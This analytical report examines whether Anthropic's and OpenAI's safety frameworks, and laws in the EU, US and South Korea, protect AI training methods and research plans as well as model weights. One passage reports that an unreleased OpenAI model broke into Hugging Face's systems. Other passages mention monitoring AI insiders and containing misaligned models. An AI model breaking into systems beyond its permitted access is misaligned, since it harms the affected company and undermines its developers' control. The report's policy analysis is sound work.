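In the table, security mostly means protecting model weights from theft. For known weapons, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the ways customers reach a model, such as a chat app. For new weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced groups, and for automated research, groups backed by leading states. Anthropic thinks that stopping both kinds of group would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which RAND now calls WSL4.

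A state that obtained Anthropic's training methods could cause the same harm by building its own model without safeguards, and it would have neither misused a product nor stolen any weights. To explain what doubling the pace of progress means, a footnote in Anthropic's policy uses an example in which a year brings 3 times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in methods, for a ninefold gain overall. The numbers are only an illustration, but the threefold improvement is close to the yearly gain that RAND reports from better methods. On those figures, someone who stole a year's worth of methods and could apply them all would gain roughly as much as by tripling their computing power.

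One argument for the narrower wording is that stolen weights can be used immediately, while stolen methods cannot. This is a good argument for weapons capabilities, where much of the danger comes from many people having a model without safeguards. It is weaker for automated research, where Anthropic is concerned about leading states, which have the computers and engineers to use a stolen method.

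Anthropic's own plan for that capability does cover more than weights. The company aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development that it searches with AI for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders". Such a system might flag an employee who opened every training memo in a week. But the logs would probably also show which experiments the company ran and their results, so a thief who got into them could learn a great deal from one place.

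The policy also recommends internal compartments to limit what a misaligned AI system or a malicious employee could do with the company's models. Any protection for methods would be a side effect.

The clearest mention of know-how is in the rules on publication. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, regular assessments of how dangerous its models are, and may redact "technical details of our models and training methodologies". Outside reviewers may not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic used to give the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy reduced this guarantee to at least 200 people, because some of the material is sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization". Anthropic evidently treats its methods as secrets and has clearance levels for them, but it doesn't promise in the policy to defend them against theft.

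### An older plan that named methods

Anthropic did describe such a defence in October 2024, in an entry on its web page about changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The entry outlines the security it was planning for ASL-3, its name for the protections it applies to models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons. The plan included clearance levels and permissions for each role to control which employees could reach "sensitive assets and data including training techniques and hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate.

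Anthropic also planned to monitor access to "model weights and high value IP", set up a programme for reporting insider risks, and regularly sweep its premises for listening devices. Such sweeps are meant to find the kind of recorder that OpenAI staff found two years later. Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place, but it called the whole outline "non-binding" and left itself room to drop any part.

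Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The summary of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two aims for the standard: making models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained". Controls on training techniques may well have remained part of the work, since they also make it harder to reach the weights, but outsiders can't tell from the stated aims.

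In February 2026, Anthropic was choosing one to three ambitious security projects, which it called "moonshots". One candidate, listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was "an attempt to identify our most valuable algorithmic IP" and find a way to give it extra protection. The wording suggests that the company had not yet finished identifying that IP, which would be the first step towards any of RAND's insight levels.

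By April, Anthropic had picked two other projects. One was a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, to see how much productivity the staff would lose. The other was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering. Anthropic may have pursued the inventory elsewhere, and a company with limited security staff could reasonably do other work first. The mock-up could also help protect methods, because researchers would develop them inside the secured systems.

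In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." This is broader than the policy, but it is hard to know by how much, because compromising training could mean copying the recipe or secretly altering the run, and readers have to guess what "etc." covers.

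### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI wrote one framework for its own purposes and another to satisfy new laws. The first, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach a "High" or "Critical" threshold in each area. At High, OpenAI requires security practices that include layered defences, regular access reviews, software checks, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

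The list describes how OpenAI secures its systems but doesn't inventory what is on them, and the word "weights" does not appear in it. The closest it comes to defining its scope is a requirement to study "attack vectors relevant to frontier AI model access or misuse", which suggests that OpenAI had the model in mind. Several practices are still general enough to cover know-how. OpenAI limits access to "systems and data" based on people's jobs and what they need to know, and it tests its corporate and research systems as well as its products. If OpenAI applied that access rule to every memo about training, its researchers would already be working under something like ISL2.

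For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI requires only these security practices at High, while in the other two areas it also requires protection against misuse before release. A model at that threshold gives every researcher the equivalent of a capable engineering assistant, so the lab produces methods faster, and those methods would be an obvious target. OpenAI, however, says it set the requirement because it wants its security investments well advanced before a model can improve itself without people.

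OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is written for regulators and meant to meet baseline requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it protects "critical assets, including model weights, training data, and customer data". The company encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access to them, and logs that access. It also screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run its models.

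RAND's insight levels exclude raw datasets, while OpenAI's list names training data but not the methods for producing it. For a training mix like Olmo 3's, OpenAI's wording covers the text, but it covers the short file of mixing rules only if OpenAI also considers that file a critical asset, which the word "including" allows. The list also omits source code, although after finding the recorder, OpenAI said it had no sign that the employee had taken any of three things, one of which was source code.

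The *Preparedness Framework* may change soon. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and no new version appears to have come out by late November. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) emphasizes monitoring, alignment and containment.

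Measures meant to contain a model can also make theft harder. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and has cut the whole cluster off from the internet. An intruder would find it harder to send files out of such a cluster, including model weights and training recipes. OpenAI presents the change as protection against its own models, and it does not protect files kept elsewhere, such as memos in the company's document store.

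### Which assets do the texts name?

In the table, "explicit" means the company names the asset as something to protect or monitor. "Implied" means the wording is broad enough to include the asset, or a general measure would cover it. The line between "implied" and "absent" is a matter of judgement, and a generous reader could mark some "absent" cells as "implied".

| Asset | Anthropic, policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic, roadmap (October 2026) | Anthropic, ASL-3 plans (October 2024) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
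|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Explicit: "theft of model weights" | Explicit: "our model weights" | Explicit: "access to model weights" | Implied by limits on access to models | Explicit: "model weights" |
| Training code | Implied by logs of development work | Implied by "model training, etc." | Implied by "high value IP" | Implied by rules for secure software development | Implied by "critical assets" |
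| Methods | Implied by redaction of "training methodologies" | Implied by "model training, etc." | Explicit: "training techniques and hyperparameters" | Implied by need-to-know access | Implied by "critical assets" |
| Data | Implied by checks for manipulated training data | Implied by "model training, etc." | Implied by data classification | Implied by limits on access to "systems and data" | Explicit: "training data, and customer data" |
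| Research plans | Absent | Absent | Implied by "high value IP" | Implied by need-to-know access | Implied by "critical assets" |
| Staff and communications | Staff explicit: "concerning behavior by insiders". Conversations absent | Staff explicit: "insiders (both human and AI)". Conversations absent | Staff explicit: "insider threat program". Conversations implied by sweeps for listening devices | Staff explicit: "internal adversaries". Conversations absent | Staff explicit: "employees and contractors". Conversations absent |

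Neither company names its research plans anywhere. Methods are explicit only in the oldest of Anthropic's three texts, the one it called non-binding.

Every column mentions staff, but as a possible threat to other assets. Only Anthropic's sweeps address the risk of someone listening to an honest employee. Neither Anthropic's text nor OpenAI's mentions elicitation or conference talks, although OpenAI trains its staff about elicitation.

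### One recipe under two wordings

Suppose a company keeps a new training recipe in a code repository and explains it in a ten-page memo. A contractor with an ordinary staff account copies the memo and sells it to a competitor. The company's obligations before the theft depend on how it worded its security promise.

Suppose first that the company had promised only to prevent the theft of model weights, the wording in Anthropic's current recommendations. It would have to find every copy of the weights, restrict and log access to them, and secure the software that can reach them. An auditor could ask for the list of people with access and test whether anyone else could get in. The memo would matter only if it helped someone reach the weights, for instance because it contained a password. The company could leave the memo open to all 2,000 employees and still keep its promise. After the sale,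 the company would have no failure to report under the policy, because no weights had been stolen.

Suppose the company had turned Anthropic's 2024 plan into a promise. The plan treats training techniques and their settings as sensitive assets, so the company would have to classify the memo and grant access to it by role. It would also have to monitor who opened its most valuable intellectual property. The contractor might still get the memo if his job required it, but an unusual download could raise an alert, and the company would have a log to show investigators. An auditor could pick a recipe at random, ask who had been able to read it in the past month, and conclude that the company had broken its promise if everyone had.

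The broader wording would still have gaps. The company decides what counts as "high value IP", so it could label three famous techniques and leave out the rest. RAND's insight levels have the same problem. A researcher who resigned and described the recipe from memory would leave nothing in the logs. The plan also would not clearly cover a list of failed experiments, which is neither a technique nor a setting.

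The broader promise would also be harder to keep. The narrow one restricts perhaps a few dozen people who work directly with the weights, while the broad one requires the company to sort thousands of documents by sensitivity and may require every researcher to get permission before reading about a colleague's training run. That gives a lab a reason to choose the narrow wording even if it takes method theft seriously.

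### Which attackers count?

The strength of a promise to protect an asset also depends on which attackers it covers. OpenAI writes in the *Preparedness Framework* that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", but doesn't specify how capable those adversaries are. The phrase could cover anyone from a hobbyist to a foreign intelligence service, so a reader can't match it to one of RAND's levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes personnel risks but does not grade attackers by capability either.

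Anthropic has been more specific about what its security standard excludes. Until May 2025, ASL-3 security left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to Anthropic's changelog, the danger at that level came from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic also reasoned that employees added little to the risk because only a few might be able to steal a model.

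That reasoning makes sense for weights but not for methods, which many more employees know. Insiders also matter more for methods because jailbreaking a chatbot won't reveal a training recipe. If Anthropic applied the ASL-3 rule to methods, it would not guard against some of the people most able to take them.

The company's plans since then give more weight to insiders. It aims to have its "eyes on everything" monitoring in place by 1 January 2027 and to watch for suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. For the automated-research capability, it also recommends that even a company's chief executive should be unable to get around the rules on using its models. This recommendation covers insiders misusing a model, but not insiders disclosing a method.

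Another of Anthropic's recommendations fits weights much better than training methods. Anthropic suggests that developers who are all bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Theft by a careful competitor is tolerable if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from reckless users. But competitors with their own data centres have the most to gain from stealing a training method.

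### Promises, aims and descriptions

OpenAI writes that it "will require" its security practices for High models, the strongest wording in any of these texts. The requirement applies once OpenAI itself decides that a model has reached the threshold. The company also commits to regular outside audits of its controls and to publishing summaries of the findings, so outsiders can check whether the summaries appear. However, the practices are in an appendix headed "Illustrative safeguards", so it isn't certain that OpenAI considers itself bound by every item.

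The framework does not yet have a security standard for the Critical threshold, but it commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for cyberattacks and required stronger safeguards. The announcement has sections on abuse by attackers and on the model's own behaviour. Readers will have to wait for the rewritten framework to learn what Critical means for the security of methods.

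The *Frontier Governance Framework* is mostly in the present tense. OpenAI writes that access "is tightly managed" and that it monitors systems continuously. These descriptions do not commit OpenAI to doing the same next year, though it promises to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A regulator could still show that a description is false today, for example by finding that one person can open the weights without approval, and would not need to argue about what OpenAI had intended.

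Anthropic has moved from promises towards aims. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate measures were in place. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic expects to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. RAND's fourth security level appears only among those recommendations. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

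Anthropic makes two firmer commitments. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It must also keep to any safety or security measure it describes in a Risk Report, or report any noteworthy change. If a future Risk Report described access controls for training recipes, for example, Anthropic would break its own policy by dropping them without reporting it. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good enough.

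Anthropic describes the aims in its roadmap as public goals against which it will grade itself. For example, the goal for the mock-up, one of the moonshot projects, included isolated networks and "commensurate physical security controls", with a first phase due by 15 May 2026. In May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements, and said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It said it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, and was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not focused on the physical controls.

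Anthropic has published all of this, including the shortfall, and few companies publish as much about a missed deadline. But Anthropic set the goal, moved the date and assessed the result itself. Its general hardening goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and it publishes the roadmap only in redacted form. Readers would need to see the whole list to check whether Anthropic had met that goal.

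### What outside readers think

Critics have focused on how binding the frameworks are. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewritten policy, concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on decisions about releasing models. He objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He accepts separating aims from commitments in principle, but he thinks that even what Anthropic still calls commitments are not really commitments.

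His conclusion seems too strong for security. The duty to maintain ASL-3 protections and the rule on Risk Reports are both specific enough that Anthropic could violate them. His conclusion better describes the higher levels, where the policy lets Anthropic proceed, with some exceptions, without the security it recommends to everyone. For example, the company promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is far ahead with a model that can automate research and it can't yet argue that the risk is contained.

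The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism. Its author is "moderately worried" about where the thresholds lie, especially for cyberattacks, and points out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. If a threshold is too high, even a well-written security duty starts too late. This matters particularly for methods, because researchers develop them before anyone can test the finished model. A recipe may have been in an open repository for months by the time the model it produced reaches the High threshold.

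Both are individual commentators' judgements, not scores, about whether the company has bound itself. A framework could meet that test while protecting only weights.

### Why a company might promise less than it does

Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". A spy would see from a published list of controls which ones are missing. Publishing an inventory of the company's most valuable methods would be worse, because a spy would then know what to ask about.

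Detailed promises also go out of date. Anthropic used to define its safety levels by lists of required controls, but now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. If a lab had promised in 2024 to use a particular access-control tool and the tool became outdated, the lab would have to break its promise or keep using the tool.

The documents also have a limited purpose. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on catastrophic risks and writes that it is "not designed to be comprehensive". If a competitor steals a cheaper training method, the company loses money, but nobody outside it is necessarily in danger. On this view, employment contracts and ordinary corporate security should cover methods, and leaving them out of a safety framework doesn't show how well the company guards them. But Anthropic itself treats rapid progress in AI research as a possible catastrophic risk, and stolen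 methods speed up research for whoever has them.

A company may also prefer not to promise something it could fail to deliver, since breaking a public commitment can lead to bad press, and perhaps lawsuits or attention from regulators. It can let an unpublished practice lapse without these consequences.

There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic both do more than they promise. OpenAI has reportedly used "information tenting", but its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not describe compartments for research. Anthropic mentions its clearance levels in its policy only because it had to explain who may read a Risk Report.

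### Why unpublished measures are hard to rely on

A company can drop an unpublished security measure without anyone outside noticing. When Anthropic narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 covers, it had to change a published text and record the change, so critics could read the reasoning and object. If Anthropic has since relaxed its controls on "training techniques and hyperparameters", public documents might not show it, because the only text that names them was never binding.

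Competitors also need to see one another's measures. Anthropic promises to match competitors' precautions in some circumstances, if it has strong evidence of what those precautions are. It hopes that "legible demonstrations" of safety will prevent a race to the bottom. If every lab keeps private how it protects its methods, no lab can tell whether its protection is better or worse than the others', and a lab that spends less on protection won't look worse by comparison.

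Outside audits only partly solve this. OpenAI reports that it is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and has SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period. But the company chooses which systems the ISO 27001 certificate covers and which controls the SOC 2 auditor tests, so a customer can't conclude from the certificate that it includes training recipes.

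A company may not keep the promises it publishes, and a lab with no published policy on methods may protect them better than one with a long policy. But anyone without inside access, such as a government choosing a supplier, can judge only by the published text and the audits.

The need for secrecy explains why a company would hide its security controls, but it is a weaker reason not to name the kinds of asset they protect. Anthropic said publicly in 2024 that it planned to restrict access to training techniques, and that statement would have been almost useless to a spy. A company could say the same about code, research plans and failed experiments without revealing where it keeps them or who can open them.

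## Which laws protect a lab's know-how?

A lab that leaves its training methods out of its published framework may still have legal duties to protect them. The security rules in new AI laws mostly cover unreleased model weights, so they add little protection for know-how. Older laws on trade secrets, exports and classified information cover know-how more directly, but much of that law applies only after a theft or only to work connected to government.

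### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes this as a duty to protect models from unauthorised access, release or theft. Recital 115, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, lists algorithms and datasets alongside weights and servers as things a developer could secure. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties.

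The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns Article 55 into concrete measures for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers can sign the code or show compliance another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, so it has to use the second option. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

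The code's security appendix has a section on "unreleased model parameters" (weights). Signatories must register every device that holds them, encrypt them, and raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. They must also harden the software that can reach the weights, for example by limiting its output. The appendix has no such section for code, methods or research plans. It mentions training data once, in a requirement that signatories check it for signs of tampering.

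The code's general measures still make know-how, such as a training memo, harder to steal. Signatories must use strong logins, filter out phishing emails, control removable storage, update software and watch all their networks and devices for intruders.

The rules on insiders are narrower. Signatories must run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access, so a researcher who knows the whole training recipe but couldn't get such access doesn't need one. Signatories must also inspect data centres and "other sensitive working environments" for unauthorised people or devices. A broad reading of that phrase could cover a conference room like the one at OpenAI, but the measure's stated aim is to keep people away from systems that host the weights.

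The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. A lab could therefore develop a new training recipe on small models, as the Olmo 3 team did, before the code's security rules applied to any of the work. For larger models, the rules stop applying once the developer publishes the weights, even if it keeps the training method secret.

### The wording that Europe dropped

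An earlier version of the code covered much more. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have committed signatories to protecting both unreleased weights and "unreleased associated assets", which it defined as "any information critical to the training of the model", such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code. It also set RAND's third security level, or an equivalent, as the minimum level of protection.

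Neither requirement is in the final code, published four months later. Signatories instead choose their own "Security Goal", which names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. They must explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how their measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report.

The drafters may have narrowed the duty because Article 55 refers only to the model and its infrastructure, so a rule on training code could have seemed to add to the Act. Recital 115 mentions algorithms and datasets, which weakens that argument. The drafters may also have wanted to limit costs, since a lab has far more documents about training than copies of its weights.

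CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It thought the chapter might influence expectations worldwide.

Before releasing a model, the code's signatories must send the AI Office a high-level description of their training method and of the techniques they plan to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but the code has no specific rule for how a lab should protect the same research plans internally.

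### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must explain how the developer prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission, and weights are the only asset this clause names.

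The incident-reporting rule has the same limit. A developer must tell the state about the theft of a model's weights if the theft causes death or injury. It doesn't have to report a stolen training recipe unless the theft leads to some other reportable incident.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is intended "to create more transparency", and it lets developers decide how strong their security should be. Developers may also redact parts of the framework they publish to protect trade secrets, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. The law therefore allows a lab to keep its methods secret but does not require it to.

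SB 53 can still make a company's own broader promise enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for California, and it names training data as a critical asset. If OpenAI left its training data unprotected, the state could argue that the company had broken its framework, although OpenAI might reply that the lapse was unrelated to catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise companies to name as few assets as possible in their frameworks.

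New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York.

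Under New York's act, large developers will have to publish their cybersecurity practices. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* describes that requirement in general terms and gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that a company has to report. Because lawmakers followed California closely, the act probably doesn't add a separate duty to protect methods.

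### Critical technical artifacts

The US government briefly had a broader term for what a lab should protect. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), used "critical technical artifacts" for items that "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using powerful AI capabilities". Under the memorandum's formal definition, these are usually specific to one model or a group of related models. They include weights and, in some cases, the associated training data and code.

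A file with the exact settings for one model would probably meet that definition, because it would make the model much cheaper to recreate. A general technique that improves any model fits less well. The memorandum dealt with techniques separately. In it, Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to proprietary information on training techniques, algorithmic improvements or critical technical artifacts.

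Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains that the instruction was a response to "gray-zone methods", tactics that don't trigger a clear legal response. For example, a foreign investor might ask for a seat on a lab's board and learn its research plans in meetings. The instruction gave the committee a reason to look for such tactics, but it bound only government agencies. A lab with no foreign investor could have left every artifact unprotected without violating the instruction.

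President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the Biden memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. The new memorandum does not use the term "critical technical artifacts". The foreign-investment committee can still examine deals that involve sensitive technology, because its powers come from statute and from a 2022 executive order that NSPM-11 doesn't mention.

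Trump's memorandum instead offers labs help, which they can decline. It gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI technologies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint security research, better protection for data centres and help with vetting staff. Help with vetting would be particularly useful for protecting know-how, because a private company can't see what an intelligence agency knows about a job applicant.

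Another order that month similarly made protecting American "ingenuity and intellectual property" an aim of federal policy and relied on voluntary cooperation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms don't single out any asset for protection, but an auditor could test how a lab protects its training recipes if the lab included them in its controls.

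The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is also voluntary. It recommends that developers plan for attacks on AI systems, including attacks that corrupt training data and attacks that use a finished model to infer what data it was trained on. The dropped European draft is the only one of these texts that named methods as something a lab itself should secure.

### What trade-secret law does

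Trade-secret law can cover nearly everything a lab knows that its competitors don't. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret can be technical, scientific or business information in any form, whether or not it is written down. The information must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Code, datasets, training recipes and roadmaps can qualify.

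Failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight leaves it unclear whether such results count, so trade-secret law is broader on this point than the security standard.

A lab can sue over a stolen trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to protect it. A lab that leaves a recipe open to every visitor breaks no law, but it may have no claim if somebody takes the recipe. Courts usually look for confidentiality agreements, access limits and labels on sensitive documents, and they don't expect a company to stop a foreign intelligence service. A lab at about ISL2 could probably satisfy them, so it has little legal reason to go further. A defendant could also argue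 that the owner was careless, and complaints like those about wide internal access at OpenAI would help make that case.

If the owner wins, a court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and pay damages, and can double the damages for deliberate theft. Prosecutors can also bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The maximum sentence is 10 years for ordinary theft of trade secrets and 15 years for theft intended to benefit a foreign government. The threat of prison may deter some thieves, but it's unlikely to deter a spy who works from abroad. Courts also can't remove the knowledge a competitor has gained once it has learned a method.

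The law gives labs much less control over what former employees remember. The Ohio Supreme Court held in 2008, in a case about a client list, that memorised information can still be a trade secret. But the federal act forbids judges to block someone from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". California, where many AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A researcher can therefore move from one lab to another with a good sense of what works, and the former employer has a case only if it can show that a particular secret was used or disclosed.

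Competitors may also discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Neither counts as theft.

### When a conversation is an export

US export rules could impose duties on a lab before anything leaks. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Someone can release technology by talking about it or letting another person see it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people with refugee status or asylum.

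If the department required a licence to share a certain training method with China, an American engineer in San Francisco who explained the method on a whiteboard to a Chinese colleague on a work visa would count as exporting it to China. The lab would need a licence before the conversation, and a deliberate violation could mean up to 20 years in prison. To comply, the lab would have to know the immigration status of everyone in the room and keep the method out of shared channels, which in practice would require a compartment.

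These regulations already bind every AI lab in the United States, but what a lab must do depends on what is on the control list. The list includes the technology behind advanced chips, so a lab that designs its own processors may well need licences for some of its staff. In January 2025 the department added an entry for frontier models, which covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 calculations but not training methods. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule that created the entry and would not enforce it in the meantime.

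Ordinary know-how about training language models has generally fallen into a residual category that rarely needs an export licence, unless the information goes to an embargoed country or a barred recipient. The US government could change this fairly quickly. In August 2022 it restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China by sending the company a letter, without first publishing a rule. A letter about a method would be harder to write, because officials would have to describe the secret precisely enough for the lab to know what it couldn't discuss.

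### The exemption for published research

A control on methods would also have to work around an exemption for "fundamental research". The export regulations don't apply to technology from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions on sharing them. Anything already published without restriction is also exempt, whether in a journal, on a website or at an open conference.

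The policy dates from 1985, when President Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Supporters of the exemption argue that science depends on open exchange and that restricting information anyone can download is pointless.

Most of a commercial lab's secret work doesn't qualify for the fundamental research exclusion from US export controls, since the lab doesn't intend to publish it. The Allen Institute's work on Olmo 3 clearly does qualify. An export control could therefore apply to a training recipe in OpenAI's repository but not to an equally good one in a university paper. The control would slow the spread of a method only as long as every group that knew the method kept it secret.

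A lab could also usually take an unclassified method out of the rules by publishing it. To stop a lab from publishing, officials would need another legal power and would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

A lab can also lose the fundamental research exemption by following RAND's security levels. At ISL4, a lab reviews its researchers' papers and holds back sensitive results, and research restricted this way doesn't count as fundamental research. This has little effect while the export control list doesn't cover training methods. If the government added them, the most careful labs would have the most material under export control.

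### Why classification rarely applies

Classification comes closest to a legal standard for protecting know-how. People who handle classified information need a government clearance and a reason to know it. They can discuss it only in approved places and must submit some of their writing for review before publication. A company that holds such information also needs an approved facility and an insider-threat programme. RAND borrowed many of these rules for its top insight levels.

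The US government can't simply apply classification rules to a private lab's discoveries. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, it can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A training method that a company develops with its own money for its own products normally meets none of these conditions. A lab with a defence contract has to follow the classification rules for that work, but they don't cover its commercial research.

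Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it, so a private physicist's own discovery could in theory be secret as soon as it was made. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other people published similar information. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI, and the case suggests that an idea would be hard to keep restricted once several people had reached it independently.

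The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order anyone who applies for a US patent to keep the invention secret if publishing it would harm national security, even if the invention came from private work. A lab that wants to keep a training method secret has little reason to apply for a patent, though, because the patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months.

### How South Korea protects core technology

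South Korea, for example, requires private companies to protect some industrial know-how before any leak occurs. Its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology applies this duty to companies that hold technologies the government has designated "national core technologies". They must set up protected zones, control who enters, and manage the staff who handle the technology, including when those people leave. A company must also notify the government before exporting a core technology, or get its approval if public research money helped fund the technology.

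South Korea also sets a minimum prison sentence for the most serious leaks, whereas the US law on economic espionage sets only a maximum. Since July 2025, someone who leaks a national core technology for use abroad has faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, more than $4 million.

The duty depends on a government list, which mostly covers fields such as semiconductors, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. Officials can describe a chip-making process by the size of its features, and the process may stay valuable for years. A training method is harder to define and may be out of date within months, so a competitor could publish the idea before a ministry finished drafting the entry. A broader entry, such as "unpublished methods for training frontier models", would avoid that delay, but it would cover thousands of ordinary documents.

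### Which assets have no legal protection in advance

The table applies to a private frontier lab that does business in the United States and Europe. It leaves out work under government contracts.

| Asset | Duty to protect it in advance | Remedy after a theft | Where neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Yes, under the EU's AI Act. In California, large developers must publish and follow their own practices | Trade-secret claims and prosecution | Copies made after the developer releases the weights |
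| Training code | No specific duty, though the EU code's general network security helps | Trade-secret and copyright claims, prosecution | Software that a competitor writes independently |
| Methods | No specific duty, with the same indirect help | Trade-secret claims and prosecution, if the lab took reasonable measures | Methods that competitors rediscover or infer from a product |
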